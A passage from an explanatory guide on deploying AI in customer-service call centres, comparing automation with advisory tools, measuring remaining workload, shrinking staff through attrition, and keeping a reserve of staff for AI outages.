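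Most of the workers didn't get the tool at random, so the company may have given it first to teams that were about to improve anyway. The underlying model was also far weaker than those of late 2026. A current model might help experts more, but the 15% figure isn't evidence of that. In a later field experiment, *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, Zhang and Narayandas (2025) tested suggested replies at a meal-delivery company. Response times fell by 22%, and less experienced staff again gained most. The company doesn't necessarily need 22% fewer people, though, since staff spend part of each chat waiting for the customer to type.

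In the call centre with 640 minutes of work an hour, a 15% gain in productivity would reduce the work to about 557 minutes, or by 13%. Letting the AI answer the short calls reduced it by 28%, even with a fifth of them handed back. Automation therefore saves about twice as much staff time in this example. (The chats in the study weren't phone calls, so a company should measure its own gain.)

Having the AI advise staff is safer where wrong answers are expensive, provided that staff check its suggestions instead of pasting them in. An outage then increases the work by 15%, compared with 39% if the AI had been answering the short calls. The real increase might be smaller, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers who had used such a tool remained faster during unexpected outages, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

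A company can use AI both to answer simple requests and to advise staff on the rest. But it shouldn't simply add the two savings together, because the staff who remain are likely to be the experienced ones, whom the advisory tool helped least.

### Measure the remaining work first

A company should first run the system for several months, including at least one busy season, without cutting anyone, and measure how many minutes of work are left for staff in each hour of the week. The count should include time spent on emails, notes written after calls, and calls from customers the chatbot failed to help. As in a pilot, the company needs a comparison, such as the same weeks of the previous year or a group of customers who don't get the chatbot.

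Managers should then check the result against what they see in the department. If the dashboard shows a third less work while people are doing overtime, it is missing something. The staff or their union should see the figures before the company announces anything, because at Commonwealth Bank the people answering the phones knew that customers were still calling.

### Let departures do the cutting

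If the measurements show that fewer people are enough, the company can stop replacing those who leave. Suppose it employs 150 people, needs 120, and loses 30% of its staff a year. It would reach 120 in about seven and a half months without laying anyone off.

If each person costs $5,000 a month, this would cost the company about $560,000 more in wages than laying off 30 people on the first day, although it would save their severance pay. In return, the company gets seven months to find out whether it was wrong. If waiting times start to rise when 135 people are left, it can resume hiring without having to reverse redundancies or apologize.

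Departures aren't spread evenly across shifts and skills, however. The whole night shift may leave, or the only two people who speak Portuguese. The company should list the skills it needs at each time of day, with at least two people for each, and keep hiring for those skills even while the total number of staff falls. A company that is running out of cash may not be able to wait for people to leave, but it should at least cut staff in stages and measure waiting times after each stage.

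### Keep a reserve

The rota should have enough people to cover the usual peaks, which in the example means 16 on a busy morning and 12 at other times. An outage on a busy morning would require four more. Paying four people $30 an hour to sit idle all year would cost about $250,000, which is hard to justify for a few hours of outages.

The reserve should be staff whose other work can wait a few hours, such as answering emails or reviewing the chatbot's transcripts. They need a regular shift on the phones, or they will forget how to handle calls. A shop that mostly gets questions about parcels could accept a smaller reserve and offer callbacks, but a bank needs enough people to block a stolen card at once.

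The company can test the reserve by switching the AI off for an hour on a quiet day and then on a busier one. If it finds that staff can't look up a policy or a customer's record without the AI, extra people on the phones won't help much until it fixes that.
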